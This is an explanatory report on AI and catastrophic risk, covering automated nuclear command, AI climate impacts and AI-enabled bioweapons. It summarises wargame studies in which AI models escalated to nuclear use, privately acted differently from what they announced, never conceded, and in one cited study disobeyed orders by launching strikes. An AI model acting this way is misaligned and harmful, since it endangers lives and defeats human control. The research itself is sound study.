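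The Soviet Union designed its Perimeter system to make sure a launch order would get through after a nuclear attack. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected an attack, it would first try to contact the general staff. If nobody answered, it would give local commanders the authority to launch and fire rockets that broadcast the order. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. The United States also automated the delivery of its launch order, but a person had to activate the system first.

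Perimeter could have made a hasty launch less likely, because leaders who were sure of retaliation could wait to see whether an alarm was real. The danger was that it might falsely detect an attack while communications were down. Those two failures are unlikely to coincide by chance, but a large accident or a cyberattack could cause both.

A leader might also want automation to frighten an enemy. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) argues that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Earlier experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, who wrote the paper, suggested that automated threats can be more credible because people have less control over them. An enemy may doubt that a president would choose national suicide, but an automated launch would not require the president to make that choice again during a crisis.

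### Payne's simulated crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied how AI models reason in a nuclear crisis by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The countries loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

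Every turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's move. It then announced an intended action and privately chose its actual one, which could differ. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. Nuclear-level actions had a 5–15% chance of accidentally becoming more extreme than intended, and the opponent couldn't tell when this had happened. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

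At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. The models behaved quite differently from one another:

| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with a threat of all-out nuclear attack | Games reaching all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
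| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 25% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0% | 75% |

Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because accidents escalated its less extreme choices. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, though the models sometimes reduced the violence. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

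The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, much of it about credibility and deception. At low levels of conflict, Claude usually did what it had announced, but at higher levels it often went further. Gemini wrote, "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait." Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so cautious that opponents learned to ignore its threats. As a deadline approached, it became far more aggressive, though it still tried to limit its strikes to military targets.

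The 95% figure is a share of games, so it can be high even if nuclear strikes are a small share of decisions. An average game contained about 31 decisions by the two sides together. If each decision had an independent 10% chance of being a nuclear strike, 96% of games would include at least one.

The rules also rewarded escalation, so the models' escalation isn't surprising. The instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable and willing to take risks, so some of the models' bravado may have been acting. Payne replies that the models played both leaders and kept their own styles. That supports his finding that the models differ, but without human players in the same game, we can't tell whether the models were unusually aggressive.

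### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested eight American and Chinese models with separate questions instead of a continuing game. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crises and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, a model had to recommend one of three options: no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force.

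The models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. They recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model. The contrast with Payne's results is smaller than it looks, because even a 2% chance per decision would lead to nuclear use in nearly half of games as long as his. Still, both studies tested GPT-5.2, so the design of a test affects how dangerous a model appears.

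The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader could therefore get opposite advice depending on when they asked. Asking several times would reveal the disagreement, but it wouldn't show which answer was right. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in crises and recommended nuclear use most often.

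The models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, but in only 10% when advising the United States. This gap may reflect the countries' different nuclear policies rather than bias. In a smaller check, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Three of the models chose nuclear options more often, by up to eight percentage points, when added sentences said the country's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike.

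Jensen and colleagues did not ask human experts the questions, and the multiple-choice format left out options such as asking for more information. When they added "none of the above" to a sample of the crisis questions, the models chose it 19% of the time.

### Whether newer models are safer

Research on this problem predates both experiments. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4, act as national leaders. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China conflict without nuclear options. Fujimoto and Benz also describe a 2025 study in which 12 newer models sometimes caused catastrophes without being told to, and even disobeyed orders by launching nuclear strikes, which better reasoning did not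 prevent.

The models Payne tested reasoned about their opponents in impressive detail, but little evidence suggests that newer models are reliably more restrained. These studies used different tests, so they can't show a trend. Developers have also released more capable models since both 2026 experiments.

### What the games show about real decisions

No country is known to be planning to let a language model order a nuclear strike, and Payne says nobody proposes it. The AI Frontiers essay argues that leaders would never hand a machine the most important decision of their lives, or follow its advice against their own judgement. It cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which involved nuclear decisions. People fire nuclear weapons in video games without wanting to do so in real life, and a model's choices in a game may be just as poor a guide to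 what it would do in a real crisis.

But leaders form their judgement partly from what advisers tell them. An AI that summarises intelligence could make an enemy seem more hostile, and one that drafts options could leave out a concession. Even a leader who firmly believed in human control might never notice. So the absence of concessions in Payne's games is worrying, even though the rules discouraged them.

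Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* suggests that AI might have chosen war in three Cold War crises, including the Cuban missile crisis. This is speculation, since the choice would depend on the model and its instructions. The experiments are good evidence that a model's restraint in one setting may not carry over to another. Researchers would need to compare people's decisions with and without AI advice to find out whether it makes war more likely.

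### Escalation too fast for people to stop

Miles Brundage and others have warned of a war in which automated systems escalate before people can intervene. Paul Scharre, who studies autonomous weapons, calls this a "flash war" in an interview with 80,000 Hours and compares it to a sudden stock-market crash. In one such crash, on 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell more than 9% in five minutes, partly because of how trading algorithms behaved, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law.

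Suppose two countries' systems answer every attack with one that is 20% larger. After 30 responses, the latest attack is 237 times the size of the first. If people approve the responses and each takes a day, diplomats have a month to stop the fighting. If machines respond once a second, the same escalation takes half a minute.

An automatic five-second pause in trading of an important futures contract helped end the 2010 flash crash, but nobody can impose a similar pause on two countries at war. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that without a way to halt escalation on all sides, keeping people involved in decisions may only delay it.

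A flash war is more likely to start in cyberspace or in short-range drone battles than with nuclear missiles, because an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive and a country with a secure second strike gains little by replying within seconds. Fighting in those settings could still lead to nuclear war, for example if an automated cyberattack disabled a warning system and the victim thought a first strike was coming. Johnson's *Revisiting the stability-instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare* uses fictional scenarios to show how AI-enabled weapons in the Taiwan Strait might unintentionally lead to a nuclear exchange, though such scenarios can't establish how likely that is.

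In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, the journalist Sam Biddle (2026) says he thinks the danger is no longer hypothetical. He accuses the technology industry of dreaming up disasters while ignoring one that nearly happened.

### Pledges of human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed human control over nuclear weapons in some form, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet last reviewed in July 2026. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea.

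| Country | Date | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2022, repeated in May 2026 | a human "in the loop" for informing and carrying out the president's decisions |
| Britain | 2022 | human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times |
| France | 2022 | human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions |
| China | November 2024 | human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
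| Russia | 2026 | a decisive role for human involvement and judgement |
| India | February 2026 | human control over decisions about nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | after a 2024 UN resolution | support for human control, which it urges all nuclear states to endorse |

China made its commitment in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In War on the Rocks, Scharre and Michael Depp call this a valuable first step. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* describes it as an easy promise, because leaders would be very unlikely to hand over that decision anyway. In November 2025 a Chinese policy paper added that people must take ultimate responsibility and that all relevant weapons systems must be under human control.

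The 2022 commitment by the United States, Britain and France covers the information behind a decision, while the statement by Biden and Xi mentions only the decision itself. A country could therefore comply with the Biden-Xi statement even if AI had detected the supposed attack, judged it to be real and drafted the only options the leader saw. Perimeter might also comply, since human commanders would have carried out the launch.

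The Arms Control Association says there are no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and in July it knew of no active talks among the major nuclear powers on putting the principle into practice. Russia opposes using terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because they have no clear legal definition. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the first UN meeting on military AI, held in Geneva in June 2026, as an informal exchange. The dialogue that the American, Russian and Chinese leaders promised in Shenzhen in November could go further.

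Horowitz suggests that countries could agree to keep people involved in early warning as well as in the launch decision. He also proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous weapons, modelled on the Cold War agreement that helped the American and Soviet navies avoid dangerous encounters at sea. Rivals could use it to explain an accident before the other side responded. Payne's models had no reliable way to do this.

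## What AI and AGI would do to the climate

Climate change builds up over decades as billions of people burn fuel, clear land and raise cattle. AI would affect it mainly by changing how much people produce and how they produce it. AI's own electricity use is probably one of the smaller effects, though it gets most of the attention.

### Electricity for data centres

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. That was 1.5% of world demand, according to the IEA's *Artificial intelligence*. Their demand grew by 17% that year, and demand from those built for AI grew by 50%. In April 2026 the agency expected data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. Its November outlook raised that to about 1,000, according to Kitson (2026) in *CO₂ emissions from data centres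 will rise by 70% by 2030*.

Emissions grow by less than electricity use in this forecast because power grids are getting cleaner. If electricity use doubles and emissions rise by 70%, each unit of electricity causes 15% less carbon dioxide. The energy source varies by region. According to Kitson, gas will supply about 60% of the electricity for large American data centres in 2030, and coal will supply nearly half for Chinese AI data centres. In the European Union, renewables will supply about 70%.

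The IEA expects data centres to cause about 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year by 2035, twice as much as now. That would equal 0.6% of the world's present greenhouse gas emissions.

This forecast could easily be wrong in either direction. The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but generating a video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. If people switched from simple queries to tasks that took a hundred times as much energy, they would still use ten times as much after a tenfold gain in efficiency.

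### How AI could reduce emissions

AI can also help other industries use less energy, for example by forecasting demand or running factories more efficiently. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses could save more than 13 exajoules a year by 2035, or 3% of the energy that homes and businesses consume. That is nearly four times the electricity the IEA expects data centres to use in 2030.

But energy companies have been slow to adopt AI. In an IEA survey, they named a lack of digital skills as the biggest barrier. Their data is often scattered or confidential, and much of their equipment has no digital connection. Government policies to promote AI in the energy sector cover less than half of the world's energy demand.

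Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025), in *Green and intelligent*, made a much more optimistic estimate. They concluded that AI could cut emissions by the equivalent of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2035 in just three sectors: electricity, meat and dairy, and cars. They worked in several steps:

1. They rated how affordable, attractive and accessible each low-carbon product was, using five grades for each quality.
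2. They combined the three grades into a single score, giving more weight to whatever mattered most in that sector, such as cost for power plants.
3. They used the history of similar technologies to convert the score into a market share. Adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the market fills up.
4. They judged how much AI would improve the grades by 2035, and compared the resulting market share with the share they expected without AI.
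5. They added gains in efficiency, such as more electricity from the same wind turbines.

| Sector | What AI would have to achieve | Annual saving in 2035, billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | up to 20% more output from existing wind and solar capacity | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy, ambitious case | raise the market share of substitutes from 8–14% to 18–33% | 0.9–1.6 |
| Meat and dairy, highly ambitious case | raise it to 27–50% | 1.7–3.0 |
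| Cars | more shared journeys, cheaper batteries, better-placed chargers | 0.5–0.6 |

The bottom of the total range uses the lowest figure for meat and dairy, and the top uses the highest. To reach 5.4 billion tonnes, substitutes would have to match meat and dairy on cost in every category and win up to half the market within nine years. AI might find a protein with the right taste and texture, but people would still have to change their diets very quickly.

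The figure for electricity also looks high. A solar panel can't produce more than the sunlight allows, so better management mostly recovers power that grid operators now leave unused, which in most countries is well below 20% of output. Stern and colleagues also mention that AI forecasting raised the economic value of wind power by 20%, but value can rise without an increase in output. If the gain in output were 10%, the saving would fall to roughly 0.9 billion tonnes.

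They weighed these savings against an extra 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes of emissions a year from data centres. They multiplied three forecasts of electricity use by power grids' average emissions per unit of electricity, and assumed that demand would keep growing at its pre-2030 rate until 2035. Their estimate of data centre emissions is cautious, since the IEA's newer estimate for 2035 is below their range.

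They acknowledge leaving out something potentially more important: AI's help to polluting industries, and rebound effects, in which people use more of something because it has become cheaper. They also assumed that governments would keep their climate pledges even without AI's help.

The IEA estimates that AI would cut emissions by about 1.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, according to Allianz's *Code, carbon, kilowatts*. That estimate covers energy, industry, buildings and transport, yet it is smaller than the saving Stern and colleagues expect from electricity alone. It seems the safer figure for AI roughly like today's.

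### Oil, gas and a larger economy

Oil companies use AI to find new deposits and get more out of old ones. AI can cut the time to process a three-dimensional seismic survey from a year to about two weeks, according to Inside Climate News' *AI Applications for Oil and Gas Companies Worsen Climate Pollution*.

Will and Holly Alpine, former Microsoft employees who campaign on this issue, worked with other researchers to estimate how AI's use in the energy industry would affect carbon emissions. They put AI's expected productivity gains for fossil fuels and for renewables into a model of the world economy. In the model, AI's help to the fossil fuel industry added 0.47 to 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Across 64 scenarios, total emissions fell only when fossil fuel companies gained nothing from AI, as Axios' *AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions* (2026) reports. AI would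 have to improve renewable energy four or five times as much as oil and gas to keep emissions level.

The imbalance is probably partly because fossil fuels supply about four fifths of the world's energy, so the same percentage gain affects far more energy from fossil fuels than from wind and solar power. The model also leaves out breakthroughs such as fusion or long-lasting energy storage. An adviser to the study told Axios that he didn't know how anyone could anticipate them. The results are therefore useful for judging current AI, but they don't rule out a very different outcome from AGI.

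AI could help to extract much more oil. Wood Mackenzie's *How AI can unlock an extra trillion barrels of oil* used AI to compare the world's largest fields with similar ones, and found that wider use of existing methods could recover about a trillion more barrels. Burning them all would release roughly 430 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, nearly three times what the world can still emit before warming reaches 1.5°C.

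However, extra oil does no harm unless someone buys it, and some of the extra barrels would replace more expensive oil from elsewhere. Brian Janous, a data centre developer who used to work at Microsoft, told Axios that clean technology would win anyway, and he may be right in the long run. But IET's *AI could drive more fossil fuel emissions than it avoids* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could cut the cost of drilling new American wells by about 30%, and cheaper oil gives drivers less reason to switch to electric cars.

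Together, these estimates don't show whether current AI will raise or lower emissions. Subtracting the emissions from data centres and AI-assisted drilling from Stern and colleagues' estimated savings gives a range from a net saving of 4.5 billion tonnes a year to a net increase of 0.2 billion. With the IEA's figures for savings and data centres, the range is from a net saving of 0.6 billion tonnes to a net increase of 0.8 billion. The studies have different starting points, so this is only a rough comparison.

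#### The MIT estimate

Economic growth could matter more than any of this. *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Sterman and Turliuk, 2026) sets out a way to weigh AI's emissions against the reductions it might bring, and adds AI to En-ROADS, a climate simulator developed partly at MIT. MIT Sloan's *Will AI derail global climate goals?* (2026) reports that, in the simulator, the direct effect of data centres is about 0.1°C of warming by 2100. Even a fourfold cut in the energy AI needs makes almost no difference to world temperature.

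Warming is roughly proportional to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, at about 0.45°C per trillion tonnes. To cause 0.1°C of warming, data centres would have to emit about 220 billion tonnes by 2100, an average of 3 billion a year. That is more than eight times what the IEA expects them to emit in 2035, so the MIT estimate already allows for huge growth in emissions.

In the simulator, if AI eventually made the world economy 25% larger, warming in 2100 would be 3.6°C instead of 3.3°C. The extra warming would come from an indirect rebound effect, in which people spend the money they save or earn on other things that cause emissions. Sterman gives the example of a family that saves thousands of dollars a year with an electric car and spends the money on a trip to Disney World.

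The size of the increase is plausible. The world has already warmed by about 1.4°C, which leaves 1.9°C to come in the 3.3°C scenario. Emissions a quarter higher from now on would add almost 0.5°C, or less if the extra emissions built up gradually.

But the result depends on the kind of growth AI brings and on government policy. The IEA estimates that AI-driven growth would raise world energy demand by only 1–4% in 2035, because most of that growth would be in office work and in rich countries, where extra income adds relatively little to energy use. The MIT simulation assumes no new climate policies. Sterman and Turliuk think a substantial carbon price and other measures could still keep warming below 2°C. *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (2025) similarly argues that AI's effect on the climate depends on business incentives and regulation as well as technical efficiency.

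The International Monetary Fund judged in 2025 that the cost of AI's extra emissions was minor compared with the expected economic gains, according to BusinessWorld's *Economic output gains from AI likely to outweigh emissions cost, says IMF*.

*AI and the Net-Zero Journey* (2025) predicts that AI will raise emissions at first and then reduce them by more. Sterman and Turliuk call the early emissions a carbon debt, and point out that later reductions don't undo the damage done in the meantime, since melted ice sheets, for instance, would not refreeze.

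Emissions from data centres alone would add little warming. Suppose AI added a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year for ten years and then saved two billion a year. The savings would offset the earlier emissions in five years, and the extra warming would never exceed a hundredth of a degree. The added emissions become a serious problem if AI also speeds up growth across an economy that still runs on fossil fuels.

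### The case that AGI would solve the problem

AGI might change the result because it could do far more than run existing equipment a little better. In the optimistic case, it would do decades of energy research in a few years and make clean power much cheaper than coal, oil and gas. Robots would build solar farms, batteries, reactors and electric steelworks faster than human crews. The cheap energy would then power machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

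#### Cheaper clean energy

Clean energy may be cheap enough to stop companies from building new coal plants but not cheap enough to close existing ones. Suppose electricity from a new coal plant costs $70 per megawatt-hour, of which $30 is for fuel and maintenance. If solar power with batteries cost $50, a company would choose it over building the plant. The owner of an existing plant would keep it running, because construction is already paid for and closing the plant would save only $30. AGI would have to bring the price of solar power with batteries below $30 for existing plants to close without government help.

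Cheap clean power can also replace other clean power. In *Can AI's climate benefits outweigh its costs?*, Walsh describes a simulation in which Sterman assumed that ideas from AI halved the cost of new nuclear plants. Nuclear power grew much faster and replaced many coal and gas plants, but countries also built fewer wind and solar farms, so the benefit to the climate was negligible.

That is good evidence against relying on one breakthrough, but weaker evidence against relying on AGI, which might cut the cost of nuclear, solar, storage and transmission all at once. If every clean source became cheaper than fossil fuels, together they would replace more fossil fuel use than any one of them could alone.

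Electricity is also only one source of emissions. Making cement releases carbon dioxide from the limestone itself, and cows produce methane however cheap electricity becomes. AGI might invent substitutes for cement and beef, but each would need factories and customers.

#### Replacing power plants and factories

The argument for slow diffusion applies strongly to energy, where new technologies often take decades to get from research to market, according to the IEA. Robots could speed up construction, but not necessarily the fundraising and the wait for local acceptance that Walsh also lists.

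Automated construction could make the switch to solar power much faster. The world installs roughly 600 gigawatts of solar panels a year, which average about 100 gigawatts of output because of night and cloud. An all-electric world economy might need around 10 terawatts, half the energy people use now, because engines and power stations lose much of their fuel's energy as heat. Installing enough panels would take a century at the present pace. If the pace doubled every two and a half years, as automated industry does in MacAskill and Moorhouse's illustration, it would take 12 years. If it doubled every year, it would take six.

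The panels would cover about 200,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Great Britain. Finding that much land worldwide is quite possible, but the power lines would cross many people's property. This calculation leaves out batteries and the time needed to replace everything that burns fuel.

Coal plants often run for 40 years or more. If owners replaced them only when they wore out, three quarters would still be running after ten years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in 2022 that existing equipment would emit about 660 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over its normal lifetime, enough for 0.3°C of warming. Replacing this equipment sooner would mean scrapping it while it still works, and its owners would demand compensation or resist.

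The table shows how high warming would go if total carbon dioxide emissions stayed at the present 43.3 billion tonnes a year until AGI arrived and then fell steadily to zero.

| Time from AGI to zero emissions | AGI at the end of 2030 | AGI at the end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.6°C | 1.8°C |
| 20 years | 1.7°C | 1.9°C |
| 40 years | 1.9°C | 2.1°C |

If emissions stayed level until 2100, warming would reach about 2.9°C, close to UNEP's projection for present policies. These figures count only carbon dioxide and ignore any large release of carbon from thawing ground.

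AGI could therefore make a big difference even if the rebuilding took 40 years. But it would come too late to prevent all the harm, and waiting for it before cutting emissions would add to that harm. A year's delay in starting to cut emissions adds 43 billion tonnes, twice as much as an extra year of rebuilding.

#### Removing carbon already in the air

Zero emissions would roughly stop the warming but not reverse it, because much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. In the IEA's most ambitious scenario, warming peaks at about 1.7°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100, according to a Carbon Brief article on the agency's November outlook (Evans, 2026). Reversing 0.2°C of warming would require removing around 440 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air.

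Current machines use roughly 2 megawatt-hours of heat and electricity to capture a tonne of carbon dioxide from the air. At that rate, capturing 440 billion tonnes would take 880,000 terawatt-hours. The world used 28,200 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*, so the capture would take as much energy as about 31 years of global electricity use at the 2025 rate.

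AGI could design better machines for removing carbon dioxide from the air, but physics sets a minimum energy for separating such a dilute gas, about an eighth of a megawatt-hour per tonne. Even perfect machines would need two years' worth of the world's present electricity. An economy with plentiful clean power could readily supply that over several decades.

The harder problem is paying for it. A company can sell solar power to people who don't care about the climate, but nobody would buy a slightly cooler planet just for their own benefit. At $100 a tonne, the job would cost $44 trillion, and even at $10 it would cost more than $4 trillion. AGI could lower the cost, but governments would still have to agree on how to share it, and each would prefer the others to pay.

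### Whether the missing ingredient is will

Alex Friedman, a former chief financial officer of the Gates Foundation, thinks people who expect superintelligence to rescue the climate misunderstand the problem, which Friedman calls "a willpower problem", not a lack of information. In *Superintelligence is not the answer to climate change*, Friedman (2026) imagines that people spend $15 trillion to build a superintelligence by 2035 and ask it how to live longer and better. It replies that they should stop using fossil fuels at once, and that their own researchers have already told them how to do this, which would cost more than $6 trillion a year.

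Economists have recommended carbon taxes for decades, and most countries still have none or only weak ones. At the COP31 climate talks in November, governments failed to adopt even a goal of meeting 35% of energy demand with electricity by 2035. An AGI could recommend such policies very persuasively, but voters and oil-exporting states would still have reasons to reject them.

However, political will depends partly on cost. The $6 trillion Friedman mentions is about 5% of the world economy today, but it would be half a percent of an economy ten times as large. A government that won't spend 5% of national income on clean energy might spend half a percent. Cheaper technology also reduces the need for political will. Many people now buy solar panels to save money, and would do so even if they thought climate change was a hoax.

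The energy crisis that began with the conflict in Iran shows how much other motives can achieve. The head of the IEA told Evans that it was "turbocharging" the switch to electricity, as countries tried to depend less on imported fuel. The agency thinks carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025, though the world is still on course for at least 2.4°C of warming. But Boshell (2026) says in *Is the Energy Crisis Accelerating the Clean Energy Transition?* that the same crisis has led some countries to rely more on fossil fuels. Countries with their own coal can also describe burning it as energy security.

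Friedman goes too far in claiming that superintelligence couldn't solve climate change even if it made fusion power work. He reasons that climate change will reinforce itself once the world passes certain tipping points. Some damage, such as the loss of an ice sheet, may well become unstoppable. But further warming would still depend mostly on further emissions, so cheap fusion in 2035 would prevent a great deal of harm.

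The will to act therefore matters least for new power plants, where a low enough price may be enough. It matters more for closing old plants early, and most for carbon removal, which has almost no value to the person who pays for it.

### How very fast growth could heat the planet

The growth that makes clean energy affordable could also cause warming, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, or 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The carbon dioxide that people have added to the air traps about 2.3 watts per square metre, nearly 60 times as much, so climate scientists can usually ignore waste heat.

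If energy use grew a hundredfold, waste heat would be too large to ignore. It would come to about 4 watts per square metre, similar to the effect of doubling carbon dioxide, which would eventually warm the planet by roughly 3°C. The table's figures are based on the assumption that warming rises in proportion to the heat.

| Growth in energy use | Watts per square metre | Eventual warming | Time at 2% growth a year | Time at 10% | Time at 30% |
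|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.4 | 0.3°C | 116 years | 24 years | 9 years |
| 100 times | 4 | 3°C | 233 years | 48 years | 18 years |
| 1,000 times | 40 | 30°C | 349 years | 72 years | 26 years |

Even if the energy needed for each dollar of output fell by 2% a year, an economy growing by 10% a year would use a hundred times as much energy after 61 years. Preventing this would require efficiency to keep improving almost as fast as the economy grew, which becomes harder as machines approach physical limits.

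Growth of 10% or 30% a year would be extraordinary, and nothing in current energy figures suggests it has begun. Data centres use an average of 55 gigawatts, or 0.3% of humanity's energy use. If they kept growing at last year's 17%, they would take about 38 years to reach the amount humanity uses now.

Unlike the warming effect of carbon dioxide, waste heat stops when people turn off the machines. Limiting energy use could therefore begin to cool the planet within years. Countries in a race with each other would find it hard to agree on a limit, since each would want the others to cut back first.

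#### Why solar power changes the sum

Fusion and fission power release energy that would otherwise have stayed in atoms, so they add heat to the planet. Most nuclear plants turn only about a third of their heat into electricity, so the planet gains about three units of heat for every unit of their electricity that people use.

A solar panel collects sunlight that would mostly have warmed the ground anyway. Suppose a panel absorbs 90% of the sunlight that hits it and turns 25% into electricity, which later becomes heat where it is used. On a dark roof that also absorbs 90%, the panel adds no heat overall, because the roof would have absorbed the same energy. On pale desert sand that absorbs only 65%, the panel absorbs an extra 25% of the sunlight. That equals the electricity it produces, so each unit of electricity adds about one unit of heat, a third as much as the nuclear plant adds.

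A shortage of land would limit solar power on Earth, though. A hundredfold rise in energy use would bring it to 2,000 terawatts. Panels producing an average of 50 watts per square metre would have to cover 40 million square kilometres to supply that, more than a quarter of the world's land. To get more energy, people would have to float panels on the sea, turn to fusion, or move industry into space. Energy that people collect in space heats the Earth only if they beam it down to the ground.

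#### Fossil fuels would be a problem sooner

If AGI made the economy grow very quickly, carbon dioxide would probably cause trouble long before waste heat did. Emissions per dollar of output have historically fallen by around 2% a year. To keep total emissions level, they would have to fall by 9% a year if the economy grew at 10% a year, and by 23% a year if it grew at 30%.

If energy use and emissions both grew by 10% a year for a decade, the carbon dioxide emitted in that time would add about 0.3°C of warming. Waste heat at the end of the decade would add less than 0.1°C.

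Companies in a hurry might choose fossil fuel plants because they can get them running quickly. Some American data centre developers are already planning their own gas plants because a grid connection would take too long. The IEA thinks 15 to 27 gigawatts of such gas power may supply data centres by 2030, though a turbine shortage means this may not be faster than waiting for the grid. Automated factories could also make solar panels quickly, so an AGI boom would not have to run on gas. Whether companies built gas or solar first would depend on prices, permits and any limits on emissions.

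### Solar geoengineering

A government that didn't want to wait for emissions to fall could try to cool the planet directly. The best-known method of solar geoengineering is to spray tiny particles into the stratosphere, where they would reflect a little sunlight back into space. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines did something similar in 1991 and cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or so.

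The particles fall out within a year or two, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them. Offsetting 1°C of warming would probably cost tens of billions of dollars a year, which many governments could afford. The particles would not remove any carbon dioxide, and the oceans would keep becoming more acidic.

AGI could make such a programme much easier to design. It might find particles that do less damage to the ozone layer, build better aircraft, and predict more accurately how different spraying patterns would affect rainfall. But nobody can test the full system without using it on the real atmosphere. Researchers could learn from a small trial how particles spread, but not how the monsoon responds to ten years of spraying, so even a superintelligence would have to wait for some of the results.

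Countries would also disagree about the right temperature. India might want 1°C of cooling to reduce deadly heat, while Russia might want none because warming opens its northern ports. If India went ahead alone, Russia could release powerful greenhouse gases to cancel the cooling. An AI could propose a compromise and monitor both sides' aircraft, but it could not make either country accept the other's control over its weather.

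Blame would be especially hard to settle. Suppose spraying raised the yearly chance of drought in some region from 10% to 12%. One in six droughts there would be due to the programme, but nobody could tell which ones. AGI might estimate the odds very precisely and still not resolve the dispute, because a government whose harvests had failed would have little reason to trust a rival's AI. If the spraying country and the victim both had nuclear weapons, a drought could lead to a military crisis.

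A sudden stop would be dangerous too. If spraying had been hiding 2°C of warming and then ended, most of that warming would return within a decade or two, giving farmers and wildlife little time to adapt. Countries could keep spare aircraft in case of ordinary failures, but a nuclear war or a severe pandemic might still ground every fleet at once, and the survivors would have to cope with rapid warming as well. A programme that hid only 0.3°C would be far safer, but the world would still have to cut its emissions to keep the programme that small.

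## How AI changes the risk from biotechnology

AI could make biological attacks easier years before it much affects nuclear forces, because a biological weapon takes far less industrial capacity to build. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and a country that wanted to track every enemy submarine would have to build fleets of drones and satellites. A dangerous biology project could fit in one laboratory, with a small staff and the kind of equipment that universities and hospitals already own.

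A biological weapons programme would be hard for other countries to detect. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then secretly built a weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff. Foreign governments learned its true size mainly from defectors. A country with a lead in AI would probably need years to turn it into the ability to launch a disarming nuclear strike, but a chatbot can give advice about biology on the day it is released.

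### Destructive power for small groups

Fearon expects AGI's worst effects on security to come from individuals and small groups rather than from one great power disarming another. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI would speed up an existing trend of biological, chemical and perhaps radiological weapons becoming available to more people. If AGI let anyone design, make and release a deadly and highly infectious pathogen, he thinks it is obvious that more than one of the world's eight billion people would try.

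Suppose one person in a million would want to use biotechnology to do harm. If 10,000 people have the skill, the expected number who are both willing and able is 0.01. If AI gave the skill to ten million people, that number would rise to ten. The real increase might be larger, because years of scientific training probably deter some of the people who most want to do harm.

Fearon worries slightly less about states because they fear retaliation, many have signed treaties, and they can't easily keep a contagious disease from infecting their own people. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis that also distinguishes states from lone attackers. Governments may be able to stop a lone attacker by cutting off information and materials, but they mostly have to deter a state programme.

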